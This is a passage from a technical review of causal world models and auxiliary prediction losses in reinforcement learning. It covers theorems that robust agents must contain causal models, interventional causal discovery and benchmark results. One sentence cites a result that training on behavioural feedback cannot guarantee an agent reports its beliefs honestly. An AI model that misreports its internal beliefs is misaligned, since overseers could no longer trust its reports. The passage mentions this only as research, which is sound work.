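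Masking nevertheless improved the results on CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects. Accuracy on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened without a certain object, rose from 47.7% to 68.8% when training hid four of the seven slots. With a different image encoder, hiding two slots worked best, raising accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%. Hiding four lowered it to 34.1%. A separate network, trained on these questions, answered them from the world model's representation of the video and its predicted continuation. The world model itself did not simulate the alternative events, so the score measures how useful its representation was for answering counterfactual questions.

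In a planning test on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, the agent succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same architecture without masking of past frames. This is good evidence that masking can improve control, although it doesn't show that the model learned a causal graph. A model that worked with small image patches instead of objects did slightly better, at 91.3%, but took more than eight times as long to plan. None of the planning tests involved a deliberate shift in conditions.

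### Adding a graph to the latent code

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal layer between a model's image encoder and its dynamics. The layer turns the encoder's output into a set of factors connected by a learned graph without loops. Learning this graph does not itself involve intervening on anything. Where possible, training also aligns the factors with the simulator's true variables, such as positions and velocities. If the alignment is correct, it is more reasonable to treat a change to a factor as an intervention.

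The tests used real interventions in a simulator. Ding and colleagues took a recorded scene, changed one variable, such as the position of one of three bodies attracting each other by gravity, and simulated the next image. The model then had to pick the correct result from several candidates. This task measures counterfactual retrieval, and the study did not use the predictions to train or choose a policy.

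Across 32 combinations of model and environment, the causal layer raised the share of correct first choices in 21, lowered it in 10 and left one unchanged. For one model in the gravity environment, the share rose from 11% to 41%. The layer also made some ordinary predictions much worse. In the chemical environment, one model's accuracy at picking the actual next image fell from 99.5% to 16.0%. The main comparisons used a single random seed.

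In a further experiment, most of the gain in counterfactual prediction came from parts of the training procedure other than the causal layer. In the gravity environment, the full method ranked the correct counterfactual result first 31.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% when the causal layer was bypassed and 11.5% without the layer or its training procedure. The layer did raise the accuracy of ordinary next-step prediction from 80% to 91%. But removing the alignment with the simulator's variables reduced that accuracy to 9%, so the method relied heavily on information that a camera alone does not provide.

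### Interventions that reveal the direction of an arrow

CDL can use time to determine the direction of each arrow. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies images of scenes that have already settled, such as a row of dominoes after some have fallen. Since all the variables appear at once, different graphs can fit the same observations, as in the garden. The method is given the meaning of each variable and labeled training images, but not the graph.

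The method first uses passive observations to find which variables seem to be connected. It then sets one variable at a time in the simulator to find the direction of each effect. If setting domino 2 changes domino 3, but setting domino 3 doesn't change domino 2, it concludes that domino 2 affects domino 3. The method also compares the values it reads from images with the known settings and learns a correction for each variable. For example, it can learn that a domino set at 20° tends to be read as 17°.

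In a controlled domino experiment with three seeds, 1,800 records of interventions were enough to recover the true causal graph. Adding the same number of passive observations instead left six links without a direction. Choosing the most informative variable for each intervention required no fewer records than intervening on each variable in turn, so the benefit came from the interventions themselves.

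The learned graphs had no errors in two of the eight sets of tasks and four to nine errors in each of the others, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows. Ding, Huang and colleagues also measured how well the method predicted the average effects of interventions and generated counterfactual images. In a domino test that used the same data with and without correcting the image readings, the correction reduced the error in predicted effects. The researchers did not measure return. Their model predicts only the final state of a scene, so an agent would still need a model of the intermediate steps to plan a sequence of actions.

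## Whether a robust agent must have learned a causal model

Building a causal graph into a world model has helped in some tests and not in others. Researchers can also start from an agent that already copes with changed conditions and ask what it must have learned. An old idea in control theory is that every good controller contains a model of the system it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the 1970 theorem usually cited for this proves much less, because even a policy that always takes the same action can count as a "model". The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

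Richens and Everitt prove, under several assumptions, that any agent with low regret across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

### The premises

The agent makes one decision after observing some of the environment's variables. It then receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some of the variables, possibly including ones it did not observe.

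The shifts are local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule f that ignores all other variables, for example by setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping 0 and 1:

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), the sum running over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

Here σ is the shift. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. These shifts are well defined for any causal graph, whereas a shift that makes Y depend on X in a new way would create a loop if Y already influenced X. Restricting the shifts to mixtures of local interventions therefore avoids assuming part of the theorem's conclusion.

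The agent is told which shift σ has occurred, so its policy is π(d | observations, σ), but it cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to make good decisions immediately, without experimenting on the patients.

The agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. These interventions include shifts in variables the agent never observes and shifts that hide some of its usual observations.

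The condition is that the decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the utility. Most reinforcement learning tasks don't meet this condition, but labelling a photograph does, because the label doesn't alter what the photograph shows.

Finally, the best decision depends on the environment, so no single policy is optimal under all distributions. An agent that earns the most reward by answering "yes" regardless of the facts does not need a model.

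The theorem also assumes that the environment's variables include all their common causes, though the agent need not observe them. It further assumes that whoever recovers the model from the agent's behaviour knows the utility function.

### The three theorems

If the agent's regret is zero, its policies under all the mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for every variable that influences the utility. This holds for almost all environments, meaning that it holds with probability 1 when an environment's probabilities and utilities are drawn at random. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where one variable changes only the spread of another and the expected utility depends only on the second variable's average. No shift in the first variable then changes the best decision, so its influence can't be inferred from the agent's behaviour.

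If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model P′ with

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly in δ as long as δ is small. The recovered graph may lack arrows that represent weak effects.

The third theorem is the converse. A causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows linearly in ε. The result holds for any utility that depends on the model's variables, and for soft interventions in general. Researchers already knew this for exact models.

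Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. They measured how often the recovered graph was wrong and how far the recovered probabilities were from the true ones, and compared both with random guessing. The procedure recovered the hidden model from the agent's behaviour, with larger errors when they allowed the agent more regret. The simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't test whether ordinary training produces agents this robust.

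### How the proof works

Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden variable X, which is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The agent gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An outsider who doesn't know the probability can see the agent's guesses but not X.

The outsider announces a shift: with probability q, something forces X to 1, and otherwise X takes its usual value. Then

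P(X = 1; q) = q + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q.

The best guess flips from 0 to 1 when this reaches one half, at q = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The outsider tries different values of q, finds the flip, and solves q + (1 − q)p = 0.5 for the unknown probability p:

p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2.

Richens and Everitt find the flip by drawing q at random many times. In this example, the share of draws in which the agent guesses 0 approaches 0.375.

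An agent with some regret may flip too early or too late. A wrong guess reduces expected utility by |2P(X = 1) − 1|, so with a permitted regret of 0.08, the flip can happen anywhere between q = 0.325 and q = 0.425, which gives estimates of p from 0.13 to 0.26. With a permitted regret of 0.04, the estimates lie between 0.17 and 0.23. This range is about half as wide, which is consistent with the linear bound.

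The outsider can use more flips to find the arrows between variables. Suppose there is a second hidden variable, Y, and the outsider repeats the procedure while also setting Y.

| What the outsider does to Y | Guess flips at q | Recovered P(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Sets it to 0 | 0.444 | 0.1 |
| Sets it to 1 | 0.286 | 0.3 |

X becomes more likely when the outsider sets Y to 1, so Y influences X. If there are other variables, the outsider holds them all fixed to block any indirect route from Y to X. If changing Y still changes the probability of X, there is a direct arrow from Y to X.

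The outsider can also recover the distribution of Y, although the agent's utility doesn't depend on Y directly. If Y is 1 with probability y, then 0.1(1 − y) + 0.3y = 0.2, so y = 0.5. The proof continues upstream in this way, using the mechanisms already recovered to work out the ones behind them. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent has to know how the utility's direct causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and so on.

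### How many shifts does the agent have to handle?

Low regret under every mixture is the hardest premise to satisfy. Suppose the outsider in the example could try only q = 0 and q = 1. An agent that guesses 0 unless something always forces X to 1 would have no regret in either case, and the outsider would learn only that p is below one half. An agent can therefore perform perfectly under a few drastic shifts with only a very vague model.

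Intermediate shifts narrow the range. If the agent guesses 0 at q = 0.3 and 1 at q = 0.45, and both guesses are right, p must lie between 0.09 and 0.29. Richens and Everitt likewise expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. This graded version is more useful in practice, since no real agent has low regret under every possible shift.

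The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes the agent's task easier and the theorem stronger, though it may seem unrealistic. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts would cope equally well with announced ones, because it could ignore the announcement, so it must have the same causal knowledge.

In practice, an agent usually has to infer the shift as well. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes how an agent that already has a causal model could do this in a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). In the paper's example, a delivery rover that learned in a city with mild weather now has to work somewhere with different friction and visibility. The model represents each possible shift as an intervention σ on particular mechanisms. The rover keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) about the current state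 and the shift, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that, with a finite planning horizon, the best achievable value is still a piecewise linear and convex function of the joint belief when an unknown shift is added. Standard methods for partially observed problems rely on this property, which lets a set of linear functions represent the value. Losing it could have made planning much harder. The paper is purely theoretical and reports no returns.

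They also show that an agent can't always identify a shift, even from unlimited data. Suppose a fair coin starts coming up heads 75% of the time. Something might be turning half of the tails into heads, or it might be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Both explanations fit the data, but if somebody replaced the coin with one that always lands heads, the first would give heads every time and the second only half the time.

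### Actions that change the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, where actions usually matter because they change the environment. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that this assumption restricts the result to a very limited set of tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that it mainly simplified the proofs and that others could remove it.

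Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the action affects the utility through the environment. In one of their examples, which resembles the earlier garden, an agent controls the sprinkler, gains utility for wet grass, and loses utility for using water.

The recovery again uses flip points. An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, works through an example in which the agent has to match a variable A, and its decision influences another variable, B. To find out whether B influences A, the outsider sets B, which cuts the decision's influence on it, and sees which value of A the agent guesses. The outsider then varies how often A is forced to the other value until the guess flips. From the flip points, the outsider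 can work out that A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0 and 0.1 when B is 1, so there is an arrow from B to A.

The workshop paper's procedure, however, requires a lot of prior knowledge. The outsider must know all the variables, the utility function, the arrows immediately around the decision, and the probability tables of the variables that the decision directly affects. The procedure then uses the agent's behaviour to recover the rest of the model, including what else affects the outcome. For an agent that pushes blocks, the outsider must therefore already know the immediate effect of each push, which is the main thing one would want a world model to predict.

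The agent also has to be optimal. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to agents with limited regret as work in progress. When a task has several decisions or agents, they fix a policy for every decision but one and treat the fixed decisions as ordinary variables. The behaviour of a single robust agent can then be enough to work out the best policies for the others.

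### Is a recoverable model one that the agent uses?

An outsider can recover 0.2 from the agent's guesses, but the agent may never have represented that number. It could instead follow a rule to guess 0 when q is below 0.375 and 1 otherwise. The theorem establishes only that this rule contains the same information as the probability. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

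With many variables, a list of such rules would be enormous, so a network of limited size would probably have to compute its decisions from a more compact representation. This is a plausible reason to expect an internal model, but it isn't part of the proof. Richens and colleagues say that their later theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

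Showing that an agent uses a causal model requires looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found an internal representation of the board, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when that board could not occur in a real game. This is good evidence that the network used a representation of the current state, but weaker evidence that it had a model of what causes what.

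Asking the agent about its model isn't a reliable alternative. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training an agent only on feedback about its behaviour can't guarantee that it reports its beliefs honestly, even if the feedback is always correct.

The objection matters less for the present question than for interpretability. If robustness requires certain information about causes, training has to provide it, whether the agent stores it as a graph or as rules.

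### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps in a fixed environment. The agent has to achieve new goals instead of facing new conditions. The environment is a fully observed Markov process with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

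The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 subgoals. If a push moves a block with probability 0.2, the agent's behaviour determines this probability to within 0.08. This margin shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if its relative success rate stays at least this high on long enough goals.

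The proof here also uses a flip. The agent chooses between two goals, one requiring the push to work at most k times in a fixed number of attempts and the other requiring it to work more than k times. Its first action commits it to one goal. If the push works with probability 0.2 and there are 100 attempts, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first at about k = 20 as k increases.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

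They also tested the recovery on agents trained on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

This theorem implies that an agent needs less causal knowledge than the theorem about shifts does. Suppose the state consists of a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer. To plan for any goal, the agent needs only a table of how the two change together after each of its actions. The table doesn't show whether the temperature affects the reading or the reverse, so the agent can't use it to predict what happens to the room's temperature if somebody holds a match to the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires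 strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### Weaker assumptions, and a single reward

Papers from 2026 relax several of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. For a random agent, δ must be below one half, since an agent that tosses a coin between two goals and then pursues the chosen one perfectly succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, without knowing which goal is easier. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

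Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average over a set of tests. Each test is a bet on whether some event will follow a sequence of actions. If the event has probability p, and m = |p − ½| is its distance from an even chance, then an agent that bets the wrong way with probability w has a relative regret of

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If an event has probability 0.8, an agent with an average regret of 0.03 bets wrongly only 4% of the time. If the probability is 0.52, the same regret allows wrong bets 39% of the time. Low regret therefore requires the agent to predict well only when the probability is far from 0.5.

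Nayebi calls such results selection theorems, because good performance selects for certain internal structure. In partially observed environments, that structure includes memory. If two histories end with the same observation but require opposite bets, an agent that has the same memory of both has to lose one of the bets more often than necessary. A tester can't infer exact probabilities even from perfect choices on simple bets, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. To recover them, the tester has to offer the bet against lotteries with different known odds and see at what odds the agent switches.

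If choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, such tests can recover interventional predictions but generally not counterfactual ones. They also can't force the agent to learn a distinction that no test depends on.

The second limit is severe for an agent with only one reward function. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about a fully observed environment with n states and m actions. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, then each policy is equally likely to be the optimal one, so learning which one is optimal provides

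log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

This holds for any reward that is not the same in every state. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the figure is about 46 bits, while the full table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free numbers. An agent can therefore perform one task perfectly while knowing little about how its environment works. Similarly, a value-equivalent model can swap the kitchen and the study without affecting any decision.

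### From necessity to a training method

These theorems derive causal knowledge from robustness, so they do not establish that training an agent on causal prediction makes its policy more robust. If an agent needs causal knowledge to have low regret under many shifts, then any successful training method must supply that knowledge, including methods with no causal loss. Richens and Everitt note that training for reward in many different environments already gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model. The proofs do not compare training with and without an explicit causal loss. Such a loss might teach the same facts with less data, but it might also use up the network's capacity on variables that don't affect the utility, which the theorem does not require the agent to understand.

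The third theorem comes closer, because it shows that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for a known shift. But it assumes the agent has the model and can compute the best policy from it. A network trained with a causal auxiliary loss may learn to make causal predictions that its policy never uses.

The theorems do limit every training method. If robustness requires a causal model and the training data fit several, no method can guarantee robustness from those data alone. Suppose a classifier learns to diagnose a disease from symptoms, using records from one hospital. To cope with every announced shift in the disease or the symptoms, it must have learned that the disease causes the symptoms. Without further assumptions, the records are equally consistent with the symptoms causing the disease. Richens and Everitt point out that unlabelled data from other hospitals could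 help in principle, because a change in how common the disease is would also change how common the symptoms are.

The same limit can apply without any shift in the environment. Bareinboim and colleagues show that passive records, however many there are, generally do not determine the optimal policy of a Markov decision process. The records discussed earlier, from doctors who treated mainly severe cases, are an example. Training a network to predict the effect of treatment would not solve this problem if its labels came from the same records. The labels would have to come from a trial or rely on an assumption about how the doctors chose whom to treat.

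## How an auxiliary prediction loss can change a policy

A network can learn to predict the effects of a treatment very well without choosing treatments any better, even when its labels come from a proper trial. An auxiliary loss can change decisions only through the features the policy uses, so its value depends on which features it trains the network to produce.

### The combined objective

Let an encoder with parameters θ turn each observation, or a history of them, into a vector of features z. A policy head with parameters ω turns z into an action, and a prediction head with parameters η turns z, usually together with an action, into a prediction. Training minimizes

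L = L_policy(θ, ω) + k · L_aux(θ, η),

where L_policy is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, including any loss for estimating values, and k is the weight of the extra loss. The gradients are

policy head: ∂L/∂ω = ∂L_policy/∂ω

prediction head: ∂L/∂η = k · ∂L_aux/∂η

encoder: ∂L/∂θ = ∂L_policy/∂θ + k · ∂L_aux/∂θ.

Only the encoder receives gradients from both the reinforcement learning loss and the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss doesn't change the reward or the best possible policy in the environment. If a programmer blocks the auxiliary gradient before it reaches the encoder, the prediction head can become perfectly accurate without affecting the policy.

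Planning with a model and training on imagined data can also raise return, but a gain from either is not evidence that prediction improves features. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) separated these effects on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. On a scale from 0 (lowest possible score) to 1 (highest), an agent without a model averaged 0.36 on new levels. When it also learned a MuZero-style model but didn't plan with it, it averaged 0.45. The full MuZero, which also used the model to choose actions and improve its training targets, averaged 0.50, so most of the gain came from better features.

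Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Bridging State and History Representations* by removing the planning and the reward model from an agent that used a model to look three steps ahead. This left an ordinary agent with one auxiliary loss, for predicting its own next features. The simplified agent learned about as fast as the original on one simulated robot and faster on two others, but more slowly on a humanoid, the most complex of the four.

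### A useful feature and a large distractor

Suppose a robot has to push a block left or right, and gets a reward of 1 for the correct side and 0 for the wrong one. A variable x, which is −1 or 1, shows the correct side. A lamp on the wall has brightness d, which is −3 or 3 and has nothing to do with the task. The two variables are independent, and each is equally likely to take either value. Both stay fixed during an episode, so the lamp's brightness is perfectly predictable.

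Let the encoder be so small that z is a single number, a weighted sum of x and d, and let both heads be linear. If p is the share of z's variance that comes from x, the average squared errors are

estimating x: 1 − p

predicting the next observation: (1 − p) + 9p = 1 + 8p.

The lamp's part of the error has a factor of 9 because its variance is nine times as large. Using the error in estimating x as the policy loss gives

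L = (1 − p) + k(1 + 8p) = 1 + k − (1 − 8k)p.

If k is below 1/8, the loss is lowest at p = 1. The encoder then keeps only x, and the robot always pushes the right way. If k is above 1/8, the loss is lowest at p = 0, so the encoder keeps only the lamp and the robot has to guess. Going from p = 1 to p = 0 lowers the prediction error from 9 to 1, but it also lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.5. The two gradients conflict because raising p lowers the policy loss and raises the auxiliary loss.

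If z has room for two numbers, the encoder can keep both variables and the conflict disappears. Prediction may then help. If the robot gets a reward only after a long series of correct moves, the policy loss provides almost no information about x early in training, but the auxiliary loss provides a training signal at every step. When a reward comes, x is already in the features, and the policy head only has to learn to use it.

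Experiments support both parts of this account. Ni and colleagues tested 20 small maze-like tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and gets a reward only when it finishes. Training the agent to predict its own next features raised its average return, and training it to predict the next observation raised the return further, probably because the observations were small and free of distractions.

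Auxiliary prediction can help even when reward is frequent. In *ARCLE*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained agents to turn one colored grid into another by coloring rectangles, with a penalty at each step for the share of wrong cells. On random grids, the standard algorithm learned nothing, even though the agent could see the target grid. With auxiliary losses for predicting the previous reward, the current reward and the next grid, three of four agents succeeded more than 95% of the time. The losses helped less on grids from actual puzzles.

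The type of distractor matters too. Ni and colleagues added as many as 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. Agents that predicted the whole observation got worse much faster than those that predicted their own features, but agents with no auxiliary loss did worst of all. Unlike the lamp, however, random noise is unpredictable. In *When does Self-Prediction help?* (2024), Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues used a more structured distractor by adding two copies of another video game, played at random, to the agent's observations. This stopped learning completely in several cases, and no auxiliary loss had a clear advantage. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that even without added distractors, self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

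### What self-prediction learns

Self-prediction trains the network to predict its own next features instead of the next observation:

L_aux = ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − stop(zₜ₊₁)‖²,

where g is the predictor. "Stop" means that training treats the target as a constant, so the encoder can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

This loss does not depend on how large a variable is. In the lamp example, x and d are both constant, so z is easy to predict whichever it contains, and the policy loss can select x at any weight k. The self-prediction loss is still lower for more predictable variables. If the correct side switched with probability 0.1 at each step while the lamp stayed constant, and z were scaled to a variance of 1, the self-prediction error would be 0.36 for x and zero for the lamp. Keeping the lamp in z would then give a lower total loss than keeping x if k were above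 about 2.8.

There is an obvious way to cheat, which is to give every observation the same features. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this need not happen. They analyze a simplified case with a fixed policy, a linear predictor and a finite number of equally common states. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and let Φ have a row of features for each state. The columns of Φ start with length 1 and at right angles to each other. If the predictor is always the best one for the current features, training changes Φ at the rate

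dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ) T Φ (ΦᵀTΦ)ᵀ.

Multiplying the right side by Φᵀ gives zero, because ΦᵀΦ = I. The columns therefore rotate together, keeping their lengths and the angles between them, so they can't all become the same. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made the columns start to merge.

If T is symmetric, meaning that each transition is as likely as its reverse, the features also become more informative about the dynamics, by the measure

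trace[(ΦᵀTΦ)ᵀ(ΦᵀTΦ)].

This measure never falls during training, and it is highest when the features span the eigenvectors of T with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state so that the expected number one step later equals the current number times a constant, called the eigenvalue. For example, in a building with two rooms and a rarely used door between them, assigning 1 to one room and −1 to the other gives an eigenvalue close to 1. Self-prediction would therefore tend to learn which room the agent is in, and this is useful if the reward depends on the room.

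The guarantee is limited because training can stop at a less informative set of features, and the measure can fall if T is not symmetric. Even the highest-ranked eigenvectors may be useless for the task. *R2R2* (2026) points out that 1 is always an eigenvalue of a transition matrix. A corresponding eigenvector assigns the same number to every state, so it contains no information about which state the agent is in.

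Combining self-prediction with value learning gives the features a connection to reward. Ni and colleagues prove that if the features are enough to compute the optimal value Q and to predict the next features, they also determine the expected reward:

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ · E[max Q(z′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. In principle, then, the agent doesn't need a separate loss for predicting rewards.

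Voelcker and colleagues compare self-prediction with predicting the whole observation in a similar linear setting. Observation prediction generally gives better features when it is the only loss. But when it is combined with value learning and the reward depends on patterns that explain little of the change in observations, it can make perfectly accurate values impossible. With self-prediction, a solution with accurate values still exists, though training may not find it. In five small video games without added distractors, both auxiliary losses did at least as well as no auxiliary loss, and self-prediction did better than observation prediction in three.

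### Why lower model error need not raise return

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied agents that plan with a learned model. They found that the model's accuracy at predicting the next step did not always correlate with the agent's task performance. They proposed reducing this mismatch by giving some transitions more weight in training. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains the model and the policy on the same objective, a lower bound on expected return.

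*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in a single fixed task, because the model only has to be accurate in situations the policy reaches. It is more serious when the environment changes, because the policy may then reach situations where the model is inaccurate.

The link between prediction error and return is even weaker for an auxiliary loss. A low error means that the features contain enough information for the prediction, but the policy may need different information or fail to use the information they contain. A direct way to choose an auxiliary loss is therefore to train agents with many different losses and compare their returns.

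### A search over auxiliary losses

*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to search a space of about 7.5 × 10²⁰ possible auxiliary losses. Each candidate loss took some of the states, actions and rewards from a short stretch of experience and predicted others. The algorithm trained an agent with each of 100 candidates, kept the best quarter of the candidates, altered and recombined them, and repeated the process.

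The winning loss trained the agent to use a state and the next three actions to predict the following two states and two rewards. One of those rewards came from before the starting state. The search used image versions of three simulated control tasks. On a different task, swinging up a pole on a cart, an agent trained with the winning loss scored 815 out of 1,000 after 100,000 steps, compared with 582 for one trained with CURL, a popular hand-designed auxiliary loss. After 500,000 steps the scores were 864 and 841, so the main benefit there was faster learning.

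The researchers also compared the average scores of candidates with and without certain common patterns. The table shows the differences, with an asterisk where p < 0.05. "Vector" means that the agent received positions and velocities instead of images.

| Task | Next state from state and action | Reward from state and action | Action from two states | Same state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run, images | +1.3 | −31.2* | −76.0* | +42.4* |
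| Reacher, images | +28.3* | +37.8* | +3.4 | +70.7* |
| Walker, images | +22.2 | −8.1 | +29.9* | +13.9 |
| Cheetah run, vector | +94.2* | −33.3* | −109.3* | −50.2* |
| Hopper, vector | +15.5* | −11.3* | −32.1* | −25.7* |
| Quadruped run, vector | −28.1 | −114.2* | −105.4* | −82.1* |

Agents trained to predict the next state scored higher in five of the six tasks, though the difference was significant in only three. Those trained to predict the reward scored significantly lower in four. This is surprising, because *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward prediction as especially useful when rewards are not sparse, and the running tasks give a reward for speed at every step.

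These differences are only rough estimates of each pattern's effect. Most candidates combined several patterns, and the algorithm bred new candidates from successful old ones, so a useless pattern could spread alongside a useful one. Each candidate also had only one training run. The winning loss has better support because the researchers retested it over ten runs. But they trained a new agent on every test task, so the results show that the loss helps agents learn many tasks but don't test whether a trained policy copes better when conditions change.

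### New game levels and new robot tasks

Anand and colleagues added three kinds of auxiliary loss to MuZero, trained it on 500 levels of each Procgen game and tested it on new levels. The new levels had different layouts and backgrounds but the same basic rules, so this was mainly a state shift.

MuZero's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.57 with image reconstruction and to 0.64 with self-prediction. It rose to 0.63 with a contrastive loss, which trains the model to distinguish the frame that follows from unrelated ones. Agents trained with these extra losses also tended to do better on new levels than ordinary MuZero agents with the same training score, so the benefit was not just faster learning. The extra losses made almost no difference with only ten training levels, but they helped a great deal with 100 or more.

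Images decoded from MuZero's hidden states suggest why the auxiliary losses helped. When predicting several steps ahead in the game Chaser, the ordinary model soon lost the character's exact position, while the model trained to reconstruct images kept it. A value-equivalent model only needs to represent what affects value, but reward and value alone may be too weak a signal for it to learn all of that. This experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better features, because MuZero also plans with the hidden states that the auxiliary losses improve.

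The benefit did not extend to new tasks for a robot arm, where the physics stayed the same but the reward rule changed. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded on 26.5% of attempts at new ones without image reconstruction and 25.0% with it. After training on 45 tasks, the figures were 17.7% and 18.5%. When the agents trained further on the new tasks, reconstruction gave somewhat higher final success rates but did not reduce total regret. Anand and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty may be exploration, because the agent has to find out what the new task rewards even if it can already predict how the arm moves.

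### New backgrounds, lighting and camera positions

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, designed auxiliary losses for changes in how states map to images. They trained agents on clean images and tested them with new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions, while the robots and objects moved as before.

The main agent was TD-MPC2, which plans in a learned feature space and already uses a form of self-prediction. In each training batch, half the sequences had unrelated pictures blended into their first frame. One loss trains the model to predict the features of the later, nearly unaltered frames from the altered first frame, over several steps. Another trains the encoder to give similar features to altered and nearly unaltered versions of the same frame. The table shows average returns over ten training runs on two benchmarks, one with mostly movement and balance tasks and the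 other with object-handling tasks. SRM, the best of the other methods tested, has no world model.

| Agent | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |

The altered images alone did not account for the gain. On two tasks from each benchmark, keeping the altered images but removing both losses cut the return by 24% on the Control Suite and 67% on Robosuite. Removing only the multi-step prediction loss cut the return by 11% and 54%, respectively. TD-MPC2 plans with the model that this loss trains, so here too the improvement may come partly from better planning.

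This is good evidence that a well-chosen prediction loss can raise return after a change in appearance. Park and colleagues found that camera rotations remained difficult, and they did not test changes in physics or in the task. Their method also requires researchers to know in advance what the agent should ignore. If a lamp's color showed which way to push, training the model to ignore that color would be harmful.

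### What makes an auxiliary target causal

None of these losses asks for anything that ordinary prediction would get wrong about the agent's actions. To test whether causal prediction has an additional benefit, the causal target has to be different from the observational one. Let y be the quantity to predict, x a variable that somebody could set, and h the network's other inputs. A target is causal, relative to a set of training data, if it is the interventional prediction and

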